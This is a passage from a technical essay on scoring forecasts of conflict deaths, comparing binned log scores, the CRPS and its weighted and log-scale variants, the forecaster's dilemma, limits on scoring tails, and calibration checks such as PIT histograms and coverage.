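Without the artificial draws, the log score on ranges is proper for the probabilities of the ranges. With them, a forecaster who reports a probability $r$ for a range gets the same score as if she had reported $(1000r+1)/1011$. She therefore does best if this adjusted number equals her true belief $p$, which gives

$$r = 1.011p - 0.001.$$

The formula applies if she gives every range a probability of at least 1/1,011, or about 0.1%. She should report zero for any range with a lower probability and adjust the other probabilities slightly so that they still add up to one.

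| True probability of a range | Best report |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50.45% |
| 10% | 10.01% |
| 1% | 0.91% |
| 0.2% | 0.10% |
| 0.05% | 0 |

In the running example, only two ranges have any probability, and the best report for the massacre is 0.90% rather than 0.91%. With 1,000 draws, both round to nine draws instead of ten. Leaving out the tenth draw improves the expected score by less than 0.0001 bits, so few forecasters would bother. The distortion is more serious for the rarest outcomes. A forecaster who puts the risk of a massacre at 0.2% gets the best expected score by reporting 0.1%, and one who puts it at 0.05% gets a better expected score by leaving the massacre out of the forecast.

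Hegre and colleagues warn in the preprint that teams could game the score by moving draws toward the most likely ranges. This follows from the formula, which raises every probability above one eleventh and lowers the rest. Hegre and colleagues doubt that any team thinks about its forecast this way, and the CRPS gives teams a separate reason to be honest. They also suggest scoring the probability itself instead of its logarithm, but this linear score is improper. Under it, a team that believes the risk is 1% does best by reporting zero.

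The artificial draws have a larger effect on the always-zero forecast. Ten of them fall in ranges with deaths, so the evaluators score this forecast as if it gave a 0.99% risk of deaths. That happens to be close to the average risk, since between 0.8% and 1.1% of grid-cell-months have deaths in the six test years. The adjustment therefore turns the always-zero forecast into a reasonable forecast for the average cell. It also means that a model gets no extra credit for predicting that a cell in the middle of the Sahara is safer than average.

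### The running example

The table gives the binned log scores when the risk of 10,000 deaths is 1%.

| Month | Truthful forecaster | Always-zero forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet (99%) | 0.029 | 0.014 |
| Deadly (1%) | 6.52 | 9.98 |
| Expected score | 0.094 | 0.114 |

Under the binned log score, the truthful forecaster's skill relative to the always-zero forecast is about 18%, compared with 1% under the CRPS. The difference comes mainly from the deadly month. Under the CRPS, her score in that month is 98% of the always-zero forecast's, because most of her probability was 10,000 deaths away from the outcome. Under the binned log score it is 65%, because she gave the correct range 11 times as much probability as the always-zero forecast did, counting the artificial draw, and the distance of the rest from the outcome doesn't affect the score.

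The 18% figure depends heavily on the number of artificial draws. With a tenth of a draw per range, the truthful forecaster's skill would be 39%, and with none it would be 100%, because the always-zero forecast would have an infinite expected score. With ten draws per range, she would do slightly worse than the always-zero forecast. The 18% figure therefore doesn't show that the binned log score is 18 times as good as the CRPS at detecting useful warnings.

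A 1% warning beats a forecast of zero under the CRPS if the true risk is above 0.50%, and under the binned log score if it is above 0.42%. The two scores differ more on exaggerated warnings.

| Reported risk (true risk 1%) | Expected CRPS | Expected binned log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.114 |
| 1% | 99 | 0.094 |
| 2% | 100 | 0.099 |
| 3% | 103 | 0.108 |

A forecaster who triples the risk does worse than the always-zero forecast under the CRPS but better under the binned log score.

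### What the ranges leave out

The top range has no upper limit, so 1,001 and 100,000 deaths count as the same outcome. If 8,000 people die, a team that was certain of 1,100 deaths gets the same score as one that was certain of 8,000. The score is therefore insensitive to the size of the largest death tolls. The benchmark that repeats the last observed month had a binned log score of 1.12 in both 2022 and 2023, while its CRPS rose from 131 to 679.

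The binned log score's yearly averages therefore depend more on how many places have violence than on how many people die. For the main grid-cell model of Mittermaier and colleagues, the score has a correlation of 0.98 with the number of cell-months with deaths and 0.64 with the number of deaths. The CRPS has a correlation of 0.66 with the number of cell-months with deaths and almost exactly 1 with the number of deaths.

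The score also doesn't depend on how far a forecast missed. If 1,001 people die, a forecaster who was certain of 1,000 scores 9.98, the same as one who was certain of none. Mittermaier and colleagues simulated nearly perfect forecasts and shifted them at random by up to 50 deaths. The binned log score was much more sensitive to these shifts than the CRPS or the interval score. Even a small shift can move every draw of a narrow forecast out of the correct range.

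The score depends on the choice of boundaries between ranges, and a small error that crosses a boundary can matter more than a large error within a range. A forecaster who is certain of two deaths gets the worst possible score if three people die, while one who is certain of 101 gets the best possible score if 250 die. UCDP's coders could easily disagree about one death in a small clash. Forecasters can protect themselves by spreading their draws over neighbouring ranges, which they would usually do anyway if they reported their actual uncertainty.

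### Models with a formula

If a model gives a formula for the probability of every count, evaluators can compute the log score without ranges or artificial draws. *Predictive Model Assessment for Count Data* (Czado, Gneiting and Held, 2009) recommends proper scores for such models and applies its methods to patent counts and to larynx cancer in Germany. The R function documented in *scoring {tscount}* (Probst and Liboschik) returns the log score and several alternatives for models of count series.

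Several VIEWS teams used such formulas. Bodentien and Rüter used a negative binomial distribution, and Brandt compared it with the Poisson and the Tweedie. Although the challenge ranks entries by CRPS, the Unito team trained its neural network to minimise the log score of a negative binomial, which amounts to maximum likelihood estimation.

A hurdle model has a particularly useful log score. If $\pi$ is the forecast probability of any deaths and $g(y)$ the probability of $y$ deaths given that there are some, then

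$$LogS = \begin{cases} -\log_2(1-\pi) & \text{if } y = 0 \\ -\log_2 \pi - \log_2 g(y) & \text{if } y > 0. \end{cases}$$

The terms with $\pi$ are the log score for whether any deaths occur, and the term with $g$ scores the size of the death toll. An evaluator can average the two parts separately to see whether a model is bad at predicting where violence occurs or how deadly it is.

The next table shows exact log scores for the running example. All the models have a mean of 100 deaths, and all except the plain Poisson give a 99% chance of zero deaths.

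| Model | Quiet month | 10,000 deaths | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 0.014 | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| Hurdle, Poisson toll with mean 10,000 | 0.014 | 14.6 | 0.16 |
| Negative binomial | 0.014 | 23.6 | 0.25 |
| Poisson | 144 | 52,164 | 664 |

The Poisson scores very badly because it gives almost no probability to either outcome. The hurdle model beats the negative binomial because it concentrates its 1% probability of any deaths around 10,000, while the negative binomial spreads the same 1% over all positive counts. But if 20,000 people died, the hurdle model would score about 5,590 and the negative binomial only 24.7. A single unexpectedly deadly month can therefore decide a comparison under the exact log score if one of the models has a thin tail. The VIEWS version limits this penalty to 9.98 bits. For a forecast with a power-law tail, the exact score grows only with the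 logarithm of the death toll, so its expected value is finite even if the expected number of deaths is infinite.

In the form that suits conflict data, a Tweedie distribution gives zero a positive probability and spreads the rest as a density over all positive numbers, including fractions. Measuring deaths in hundreds would multiply that density by 100 and improve the model's score by 6.6 bits in every violent month. Evaluators should therefore convert the density into probabilities of whole numbers before comparing the model with a negative binomial. For example, the probability of 10,000 deaths can be found by adding up the density between 9,999.5 and 10,000.5.

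The VIEWS challenge could not have used the exact score for every entry, because entries based on past death counts or random forests often have no formula for the probability of each toll. A future competition could ask every team for the probability of each of the 11 ranges, with a small minimum for each. Teams with formulas could then report risks below one in 1,000, which they cannot express with 1,000 equally weighted draws.

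## Changing the scale and weighting the tail

The CRPS counts every death equally, so a few wars determine most of a model's average score. Evaluators can reduce the influence of those wars by scoring the logarithm of deaths, or increase it by giving extra weight to high tolls. Either method can change which model ranks first, but neither gives a forecaster much more credit for correctly warning of a rare massacre.

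### Scoring the logarithm of deaths

To score on a logarithmic scale, an evaluator replaces every number of deaths $x$ with $\ln(x+1)$, in both the forecast and the outcome, and computes the CRPS as usual. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) recommends this for epidemics as a complement to scores on the original counts. The score stays strictly proper because the transformation gives different death tolls different values.

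On this scale, an error depends on the ratio of the forecast to the outcome rather than their difference. Suppose ten small conflicts kill 10 people each and one war kills 5,000. Model A forecasts 10 for each small conflict and 4,000 for the war, while model B forecasts 30 and 4,800. Each forecast is a single number, so its CRPS equals its absolute error.

| Error | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
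| Ten small conflicts, in deaths | 0 | 200 |
| War, in deaths | 1,000 | 200 |
| **Total, in deaths** | **1,000** | **400** |
| Ten small conflicts, in logarithms | 0 | 10.36 |
| War, in logarithms | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| **Total, in logarithms** | **0.22** | **10.40** |

B scores better on counts because its forecast for the war is closer, but A scores better on logarithms because B predicts three times the actual toll in every small conflict.

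Bosse and colleagues give two further arguments for scoring epidemic forecasts on logarithms. Infections tend to grow or shrink exponentially, and a forecast's logarithmic error is proportional to its error in the average growth rate. Uncertainty also tends to grow in proportion to the number of cases, and taking logarithms removes that relationship, so large and small countries influence the average score about equally. In the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which covered 32 countries, scores on counts rose almost in proportion to the predicted number, while scores on logarithms hardly varied with it. The average ranking of the seven models differed considerably between the two scales, although the Hub's combined forecast stayed first. Scoring on counts penalised models most for predicting further growth after a peak, while scoring on logarithms gave more weight to missed rises from low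 numbers, which is closer to the purpose of an early-warning system.

The offset, the number added before taking logarithms, matters much more for conflict deaths than for COVID-19 cases because most conflict outcomes are zero. The table compares the penalty for missing a small outbreak with the penalty for predicting half the deaths in a large war.

| Offset | Forecast 0, and 10 people die | Forecast 5,000, and 10,000 die |
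|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.21 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 2.40 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| No logarithm | 10 | 5,000 |

With the usual offset of 1, the penalty for missing the outbreak is about three and a half times the penalty for the error on the war. With an offset of 10, the two penalties are equal. Bosse and colleagues suggest plotting how much each place contributes to the average score under several offsets and choosing the offset that matches the users' priorities.

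The evaluator should take logarithms of the forecast and observed deaths before computing the CRPS. Bosse and colleagues show that taking the logarithm of the finished CRPS values instead makes the score improper and rewards overconfidence. In the running example, with its 1% chance of 10,000 deaths, the truthful forecaster's average ln(CRPS + 1) is 0.78, which is worse than the 0.09 for always forecasting zero. She scores 1 instead of 0 in each quiet month, and the logarithm shrinks that difference much less than it shrinks her advantage in the deadly month.

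### Counts or logarithms for conflict

VIEWS scored forecasts on the logarithm of deaths in its first competition and on counts in 2023/24. Hegre and colleagues explain in the preprint that adding 1 before taking the logarithm is arbitrary, and that the choice matters when the vast majority of cases are zero. They also expected scores on counts to reward models that "inch up away from 0".

That expectation is correct for single-number forecasts under squared error, where the best report in the running example is 100 on counts and 0.1 on logarithms. Under the CRPS, the true distribution has the best expected score on both scales, so a forecaster who knows it has no reason to change her report. The scales differ in how heavily they penalise forecasts that are slightly too high. A model that forecasts one death every month has an expected error of 101 on counts, 1% worse than the always-zero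 forecast. On logarithms its expected error is 0.77, more than eight times the always-zero forecast's 0.09. Real models are never exactly right, so a modeller who tunes on logarithms has a stronger reason to forecast zero in quiet places.

Other conflict forecasters have kept logarithms. In *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting*, von der Maase (2025) uses them for a neural network that forecasts violence in grid cells up to 36 months ahead, and argues that a change from 0 to 100 deaths may be a more substantial signal than a change from 1,000 to 1,100. Both are changes of 100 deaths, but on a logarithmic scale they are 4.6 and 0.1. Logarithms also make training easier, because learning algorithms generally work better when the data span a narrow range.

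The choice of scale depends on the user. An agency that must provide for the victims needs accuracy in the number of deaths, while an analyst who watches for new conflicts needs relative accuracy at low numbers. Hegre and colleagues left open the possibility of adding some metrics computed on logarithms. Publishing scores on both scales seems better than choosing one, because a model that wins on only one scale probably does so because of either the largest wars or the smallest conflicts.

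### Scores that adjust for uncertainty

A logarithm transforms a given toll in the same way wherever it occurs. Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, instead adjust the score to the spread of each forecast. They call a score locally scale invariant if a small error, measured relative to the spread of the true distribution, receives the same penalty whatever that spread is. The log score has this property for continuous quantities. Under the CRPS, the penalty for such an error grows in proportion to the spread, and under squared error it grows with the square of the spread.

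Bolin and Wallin propose a scaled CRPS that is proper and locally scale invariant. With the sign reversed so that lower is better, it is

$$SCRPS(F,y) = \frac{\mathbb{E}|X-y|}{\mathbb{E}|X-X'|} + \frac{1}{2}\ln \mathbb{E}|X-X'|,$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast. The fraction is the forecast's average distance from the outcome, relative to its own spread. The logarithm penalises spread, since otherwise a forecaster could excuse large errors by issuing a very wide forecast.

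For example, suppose two places each have a 20% chance of violence, which would kill 10 people in one place and 1,000 in the other. A forecaster gets the probabilities right but predicts twice as many deaths in each place if violence occurs. Her expected CRPS is worse than that of a truthful forecast by 0.4 where violence would kill 10 people and by 40 where it would kill 1,000. Her expected scaled CRPS is worse by 0.16 in both places.

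Bolin and Wallin also tested the two scores on counts of pedestrians on 227 streets in Stockholm. Leaving out about 20 of the busiest streets halved the average CRPS but had much less effect on the scaled version. They do not recommend the scaled version for every purpose. In forecasts of disease cases in counties of different sizes, for example, it gives a person in a small county more weight than a person in a large one, and the same objection applies to forecasts of conflict deaths.

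The scaled CRPS is also undefined for forecasts with no spread, including the always-zero forecast and any sample that contains only zeros. Such samples are common in quiet grid cells. Bolin and Wallin suggest adding a constant to the spread, but the result depends heavily on that constant. In the running example, a constant of 1 gives expected scores of 2.6 for the truthful forecaster and 100 for the always-zero forecast, while a constant of 1,000 gives 3.54 and 3.55. Bosse and colleagues add that the scaled CRPS has no simple interpretation as a relative error, so logarithms are probably the easier choice for conflict data.

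Bolin and Wallin's robust CRPS is a separate remedy for outliers. It caps every distance in the ordinary CRPS formula at a chosen maximum, and it remains proper. With a maximum of 1,000, the always-zero forecast scores 1,000 whether 1,000 or 100,000 people die.

### The forecaster's dilemma

An evaluator who cares about violence might leave out the quiet months. The table shows what happens in the running example if a third forecaster predicts exactly 10,000 deaths every month.

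| Forecast | Average CRPS, all months | Average CRPS, months with deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 99 | 9,801 |
| Always zero | 100 | 10,000 |
| Always 10,000 | 9,900 | 0 |

The third forecaster is wrong 99% of the time but gets a perfect score in the selected months. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) named this problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma*. If evaluators score forecasts only when a catastrophe has occurred, always predicting one becomes a good strategy, and a skilful forecaster has to choose between honesty and a good score.

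Selecting months is an extreme way of weighting them. Suppose an evaluator multiplies a proper score by a weight $w(y)$ that depends on the outcome. If a forecaster believes that $y$ deaths have probability $q(y)$, her best report is no longer $q(y)$ but

$$\frac{w(y)\,q(y)}{\sum_z w(z)\,q(z)}.$$

Leaving quiet months out of the score gives them a weight of zero, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by assigning no probability to a month without deaths. Less extreme weights distort the forecast less. If violent months count ten times as much as quiet ones, a forecaster who puts the risk of a violent month at 1% gets the best expected score by reporting 9.2%.

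Lerch and colleagues demonstrate the effect by simulating 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and a larger unpredictable part. One forecaster knows the predictable part, one knows only the long-run distribution, and an "extremist" knows the predictable part but adds 2.5 standard deviations to it.

| Forecaster | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the predictable part | 0.46 | 0.96 |
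| Knows the long-run distribution | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 |

The extremist ranks last over all outcomes but first when only the highest are scored, and the ranking reverses in the same way under the log score. When Lerch and colleagues made the outcomes highly predictable, the reversal disappeared. Outbreaks of violence in quiet places are hard to predict, so the dilemma should be severe in conflict forecasting, and an evaluation restricted to violent country-years is vulnerable to it.

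People often make the same selection in public debate. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, an Italian court sentenced six scientists and an official to prison for failing to warn the public, although the scientists later won their appeal. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) notes that even calibrated forecasts appear too low when people examine only the extreme outcomes. In the running example, the truthful forecaster had given every massacre a probability of 1%, which looks like a failure if nobody checks the other 99 months.

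Evaluators can safely select cases by anything known when the forecasts were issued. For example, they could score the forecasts for all countries that had no deaths in the previous year. This tests how well the forecasts warn of new conflicts, while still counting the months that stayed peaceful.

### The threshold-weighted CRPS

To emphasise large tolls without creating the dilemma, evaluators can weight the thresholds inside the CRPS instead of the outcomes. The threshold-weighted CRPS is

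$$twCRPS(F,y) = \int_0^\infty w(x)\,\big(F(x)-\mathbf{1}(x \ge y)\big)^2\,dx,$$

where $w(x)$ is a non-negative weight that the evaluator chooses. The ordinary CRPS has a weight of 1 everywhere. Each threshold contributes a Brier score, which is proper, so the weighted total is proper too.

If $w(x)$ is 1 from 1,000 deaths upward and 0 below, the score equals the ordinary CRPS after the evaluator raises every number below 1,000 in the forecast and the outcome to 1,000. Statisticians call this censoring. For example, a forecast with draws of 0, 400 and 2,000 becomes 1,000, 1,000 and 2,000. If 3,000 people die, the score is 1,444. If nobody dies, the outcome becomes 1,000 and the score is 111, because the forecast gave a one-third chance to a toll of 2,000. The improper version lacks this penalty for false alarms in quiet months. In the simulation of Lerch and colleagues, the extremist gets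 a threshold-weighted CRPS of 0.575 for the highest 5% of outcomes, far worse than the other two forecasters' 0.018 and 0.019.

Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel (2022), in *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores*, prove that every threshold weight corresponds to a change of scale, in which $x$ is replaced with the total weight between 0 and $x$ before the ordinary CRPS is computed. Computing the CRPS on $\log(x+1)$ is therefore the same as using the threshold weight $1/(x+1)$, so the threshold at zero deaths counts 100 times as much as the threshold at 99.

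They also discuss an alternative by Holzmann and Klar, which scores only months above the threshold, after restricting the forecast to tolls above it. This score is proper, but it evaluates only the predicted size of a massacre. A forecaster who gives a massacre a 1% chance and one who gives it a 90% chance get the same score if they make the same forecast of its toll should it occur.

The weight $w(x)$ expresses how important it is to know whether more than $x$ people will die. An agency whose response plans start at 100 and 1,000 deaths could put all the weight on those two numbers, which turns the score into a weighted sum of two Brier scores. The drawback of an abrupt threshold is that forecasts differing only below it get identical scores. Lerch and colleagues suggest a weight that rises gradually instead.

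Evaluators should publish the weight before the outcomes are known, because the choice of weight can change which model ranks first. The following results compare the two models from the first example under three weights.

| Thresholds that count | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 400 |
| Below 100 deaths | 0 | 200 |
| 1,000 deaths and above | 1,000 | 200 |

The weight can differ between places, for example according to population, as long as it depends only on information available when the forecasts are made.

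Weighting a score towards the tail does not make it easier to identify the better forecast there. Lerch and colleagues compared a true bell curve with a heavier-tailed alternative, using samples in which about five outcomes fell in the tail of interest. For the most extreme tails, tests based on the ordinary log score identified the true distribution much more often than tests based on weighted scores. The Neyman–Pearson lemma explains this result. When one of two candidate distributions is exactly true, the most powerful test uses the ratio of the probabilities they gave to all the outcomes, which is equivalent to comparing their ordinary log scores. Conflict models are never exactly true, so the lemma is only a rough guide. A weighted score is still useful for stating which errors matter to the user.

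### Why the skill stays at 1%

The truthful forecaster's CRPS is only 1% better than the always-zero forecast's in the running example. Changing the scale or the weight does not help her. Let $p_x$ be the true probability of more than $x$ deaths. The always-zero forecast has an expected score of $\int w(x)\,p_x\,dx$, and the truthful forecast has $\int w(x)\,p_x(1-p_x)\,dx$. Her skill is therefore

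$$\frac{\int w(x)\,p_x^2\,dx}{\int w(x)\,p_x\,dx}.$$

The skill is a weighted average of the probabilities $p_x$, none of which exceeds the probability of any deaths. If that probability is 1%, no weight can raise the skill above 1%. In the running example, $p_x$ is 1% at every threshold up to 10,000, so the skill is exactly 1% whatever the weight.

| Version of the CRPS | Truthful forecaster | Always-zero forecast |
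|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 99 | 100 |
| Logarithm of deaths + 1 | 0.0912 | 0.0921 |
| Thresholds below 100 only | 0.99 | 1 |
| Thresholds of 1,000 and above only | 89.1 | 90 |
| Robust version, maximum distance 1,000 | 9.9 | 10 |

When tolls vary, emphasising the tail lowers the skill, because very high tolls are less likely than moderate ones. If a score starts at 1,000 deaths, the skill cannot be higher than the probability that the toll exceeds 1,000.

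The pooled skill over several places can change a lot, because the weight determines how much each place counts. Suppose an evaluator combines the running example with a second place that has a 20% chance of 100 deaths. The truthful forecaster's skill is 1% in the first place and 20% in the second. Her pooled skill is 4% on counts and 18% on logarithms. If the evaluator scores only thresholds from 1,000 upward, it is 1%, because the second place no longer counts. The rise from 4% to 18% comes entirely from giving more weight to the place where violence is easier to predict, not from better detection of rare massacres.

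To give rare warnings more credit, evaluators have to change how they score the probabilities themselves. Lerch and colleagues mention a score that replaces the Brier score at each threshold with a log score. The truthful forecaster's expected CRPS is 0.8% better than that of a forecaster who puts the 1% risk at 0.1%, and her expected score under the logarithmic version is 20% better. Like the ordinary log score, the logarithmic version can give an infinite penalty to a forecast made of samples, in this case whenever the toll exceeds the highest draw.

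### What no score can detect in the tail

A forecast with the wrong tail can come arbitrarily close to the best expected score. Waghmare and Ziegel describe this limit, and no choice of weight removes it. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) give a short proof for all proper scores in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*.

Let $G$ be the true distribution and $F$ a distribution with a heavier tail. A forecaster reports the mixture $M = \lambda F + (1-\lambda)G$, where $\lambda$ is a small share. If outcomes came from $M$, propriety would make $M$ at least as good a report as $G$. A share $\lambda$ of those outcomes would come from $F$ and the rest from $G$, so

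$$\lambda S(M,F) + (1-\lambda)S(M,G) \le \lambda S(G,F) + (1-\lambda)S(G,G).$$

Propriety also means that $S(M,F)$ is at least $S(F,F)$. Substituting this and rearranging gives

$$S(M,G) - S(G,G) \le \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\big(S(G,F) - S(F,F)\big).$$

The left side is how much worse the expected score is when the forecaster reports the mixture instead of the truth. If the expected scores are finite, the right side goes to zero as $\lambda$ does. But however small $\lambda$ is, the heavier tail of $F$ eventually dominates the mixture, so the forecast has the wrong tail exponent.

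For example, suppose the true chance of more than $x$ deaths is $x^{-1.5}$ for $x$ of at least 1, and a forecaster gives 1% weight to a distribution with an exponent of 1.1 and the rest to the true one. Her forecast doubles the chance of more than 100,000 deaths and multiplies the chance of more than a million by 3.5. Yet her expected CRPS is only 0.000008 worse than the best possible score of 1.5. Counting only thresholds above 1,000 makes the error even harder to detect, because the penalty falls from 0.0006% of the best possible score to 0.00003% of the best possible score on those thresholds.

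Evaluators cannot solve the problem by asking forecasters for the tail exponent itself. Brehmer and Strokorb conclude that no score always gives the correct exponent the best expected value. Suppose one did. Reporting 1.5 would then beat reporting 1.1 when all outcomes come from $G$, and lose to it when all come from $F$. The difference between their expected scores changes linearly with the share of outcomes from $F$, so the two reports would tie at some share in between. But any mixture that includes $F$ has an exponent of 1.1, so reporting 1.1 should win at that share too. Brehmer and Strokorb also prove, under mild conditions, that no finite list of quantities that can be scored, such as means and quantiles, determines the exponent.

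Using many scores at once does not help either. In their paper on tail calibration, Allen and colleagues consider a collection of proper scores that penalizes every forecast whose tail is too heavy by at least some fixed margin on at least one score. They prove that such a collection has no upper limit on the penalty for any forecast whose tail is too light. Multiplying the CRPS by ever larger numbers produces such a collection. It would separate right tails from wrong ones but could not rank two wrong forecasts, and the main purpose of a score is to rank imperfect forecasts.

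Tail-weighted scores can still detect errors that affect death tolls within the range already observed. Suppose a war kills at least 500 people every month, and the chance of more than $x$ deaths in a month is $(x/500)^{-1.5}$. A forecaster who uses an exponent of 1.1 instead of 1.5 puts the chance of more than 1,000 deaths at 47%, when it is really 35%. If the score counts only thresholds above 1,000, her expected score is 5.8% worse than the best possible. The score detects her error because tolls above 1,000 are common in this war. Evaluators should therefore choose thresholds that outcomes exceed fairly often. For higher tolls, they should use other checks, such as tail calibration, which compares the frequency and size of extreme outcomes with the forecasts.

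## Calibration checks when most outcomes are zero

A calibration check compares forecast probabilities with observed frequencies. If a forecaster gives each of 200 country-months a 10% chance of conflict deaths, about 20 of them should have deaths. An average score can show that one forecast is better than another, but not whether its probabilities match the observed frequencies. Rare violent months have little effect on several of the usual calibration checks, so a forecast that always predicts zero deaths can almost pass them.

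### Notions of calibration

Gneiting and Resin (2021), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, define several kinds of calibration for whole distributions and work out which imply which.

| Notion | Condition |
|---|---|
| Auto-calibration | Whenever a forecaster issues a particular distribution, the outcomes follow it |
| Threshold calibration | Among forecasts with the same probability of more than $x$ deaths, the share of outcomes above $x$ equals that probability |
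| Quantile calibration | Among forecasts with the same quantile at some level, the outcomes have that quantile too |
| Marginal calibration | The average forecast probability of more than $x$ deaths equals the overall share of outcomes above $x$ |
| Probabilistic calibration | The outcomes' positions within their forecast distributions spread evenly from 0 to 1 |

Auto-calibration implies all the others, but passing the weaker checks does not prove auto-calibration. The next table adds death tolls to an example by Gneiting and Resin. A forecaster issues three distributions equally often, and each of them is wrong.

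| Distribution | Forecast chance of 0, 10 and 1,000 deaths | True chance |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50%, 25%, 25% | 50%, 10%, 40% |
| B | 25%, 50%, 25% | 10%, 80%, 10% |
| C | 25%, 25%, 50% | 40%, 10%, 50% |

The errors cancel, so this forecaster has marginal, probabilistic and threshold calibration. For instance, she gives 1,000 deaths a 25% chance under both A and B, and the true chances of 40% and 10% average 25%. But an agency that receives distribution A faces a 40% risk, not the 25% she reported. With counts, a forecast can also have threshold and quantile calibration but lack probabilistic calibration, so evaluators should not rely on a single test.

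Even an auto-calibrated forecast may not be useful. Suppose 90% of countries have a 5% chance of conflict deaths next month, and the other 10%, which are at war, have an 85% chance. Overall, 13% of country-months have deaths, as in the VIEWS data. A forecaster who issues the worldwide distribution of death tolls for every country reports a 13% risk everywhere. She is auto-calibrated because she always issues the same distribution and worldwide outcomes follow it. But her forecast overstates the risk in peaceful countries and understates it in countries at war, so an agency cannot use it to decide where to go.

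Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, call this a climatological forecast. In practice it is calibrated only if the future resembles the record. Mittermaier and colleagues report that fewer than 0.4% of grid-cell-months from 1990 to 2017 had deaths, compared with 0.8% to 1.1% in their six test years. A forecaster who relied on the older record would have forecast less than half the actual risk.

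### The probability integral transform

If outcomes follow the forecasts, about a tenth of them should fall in the lowest tenth of their predictive distributions, another tenth in the next, and so on. For a continuous quantity, evaluators can check this with the probability integral transform (PIT), the forecast's cumulative probability at the outcome, $F(y)$. They plot the PIT values in a histogram with, say, ten bins and check whether it is flat.

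Counts need an extra step because their cumulative probability jumps. In the running example, where a place has a 1% chance of 10,000 deaths and otherwise has none, $F(0)$ is 0.99, so every quiet month would land on the same value. The randomised PIT instead picks a random point within the jump:

$$Z = F(y-1) + U\,\big(F(y)-F(y-1)\big),$$

where $U$ is a random number between 0 and 1. In a quiet month, the truthful forecaster's $Z$ can be anywhere from 0 to 0.99.

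Two evaluators with different random numbers get slightly different histograms. Czado and colleagues avoid this with a non-randomised version that spreads each outcome evenly over its jump in cumulative probability. Suppose a forecast gives an 87% chance of no deaths and an 8% chance of one death, and one person dies. The jump runs from 0.87 to 0.95, so three eighths of this outcome count toward the bar from 0.8 to 0.9 and five eighths toward the bar from 0.9 to 1.

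With ten bars, both versions of the histogram are poor at detecting errors in forecasts of rare violence. The table gives the expected histogram for four forecasts in the running example.

| Forecast | Each of the first nine bars | Last bar |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Always zero | 9.9% | 10.9% |
| 2% chance of 10,000 deaths | 10.1% | 9.1% |
| 1% chance of 10 deaths | 10.0% | 10.0% |

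For the always-zero forecast, the quiet months spread evenly over the ten bars, adding 9.9% to each. The 1% of months with deaths all fall in the last bar and raise it to 10.9%, which is 0.9 percentage points above the 10% expected from a calibrated forecast. That excess reaches two standard errors only after about 4,400 independent forecasts, and conflict months are not independent. The last forecast in the table has a perfectly flat histogram even though it understates the death toll by a factor of 1,000.

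Narrower bars make these errors easier to see. With 100 bars, the always-zero forecast has 1.99% of outcomes in the top bar, almost twice the expected 1%. Detecting the wrong death toll in the last forecast requires still narrower bars. With 200 bars, that forecast has 1% of outcomes in the top bar instead of 0.5%, and none in the bar below it. Evaluators of conflict forecasts should therefore zoom in on the top end of the histogram, although few outcomes will fall there.

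A flat histogram is weak evidence even without zeros. Gneiting and colleagues simulated four forecasters, and all four had essentially flat histograms. In each of 10,000 rounds, the simulation drew a mean from a bell curve and then an outcome around that mean. One forecaster knew the mean, and another always issued the long-run distribution. A third mixed the true distribution with a copy shifted up or down at random, and a fourth picked at random among forecasts that were too high, too low or too wide.

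Gneiting and colleagues conclude that forecasters should aim for the sharpest (most concentrated) distributions that are still calibrated. That advice is risky for conflict data if the calibration check is weak. A forecast that always predicts zero deaths is as sharp as possible, and it nearly passes a check that uses a histogram with ten bars.

### Coverage

The coverage of a set of intervals is the share of outcomes that fall inside them. Calibrated 90% intervals cover 90% of outcomes when the quantity is continuous, but they can cover more when it is a count. In the running example, the correct central 90% interval is 0 to 0, and it covers 99% of outcomes, so coverage above 90% does not prove that the intervals are wrong.

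Gneiting and Resin give a condition that also works for counts. If a forecast has a single $t$-quantile, at least a share $t$ of outcomes must be at or below it, and at most a share $t$ strictly below it. In the running example, an upper limit of zero at level 0.95 passes, because 99% of outcomes are zero and none are below. An upper limit of 500 fails, because 99% of outcomes are below it, more than the 95% allowed. Both intervals have the same coverage, but the condition shows that the second is too wide.

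The always-zero forecast also passes this test, since its interval is also 0 to 0. To separate it from the truthful forecast, evaluators can compare the observed coverage with the probability each forecast gave its own interval, instead of with 90%. The observed coverage is 99%, which matches the 99% from the truthful forecast but not the 100% from the always-zero forecast or the 97% from a forecast that triples the risk.

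Evaluators should also check coverage separately for places with different forecast risks. Suppose a model's 90% intervals cover 99% of outcomes in the nine tenths of countries where it forecasts a low risk, but only 60% in the rest. Overall coverage is about 95%, above the 90% target, but the intervals cover too few outcomes in the countries where people are most likely to use them.

The worldwide distribution gives every country the same risk, so grouping countries by that forecast cannot reveal that it misses the differences between them. The evaluator has to group them by something else known in advance, such as last year's deaths or another model's forecast. In the earlier example, this would show a forecast risk of 13% against observed frequencies of 5% in peaceful countries and 85% in countries at war. Statisticians call a forecast cross-calibrated if it stays calibrated given the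 information of all the other forecasters.

Grouping months by outcome shows how often the intervals contained the toll when people died, but low coverage in violent months does not mean that the forecaster reported the wrong probabilities. In the running example, the correct forecast's interval covers every quiet month and none of the violent ones, so its coverage of violent months is 0%. The forecaster's dilemma arises from the same kind of selection by outcome.

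### Reliability diagrams

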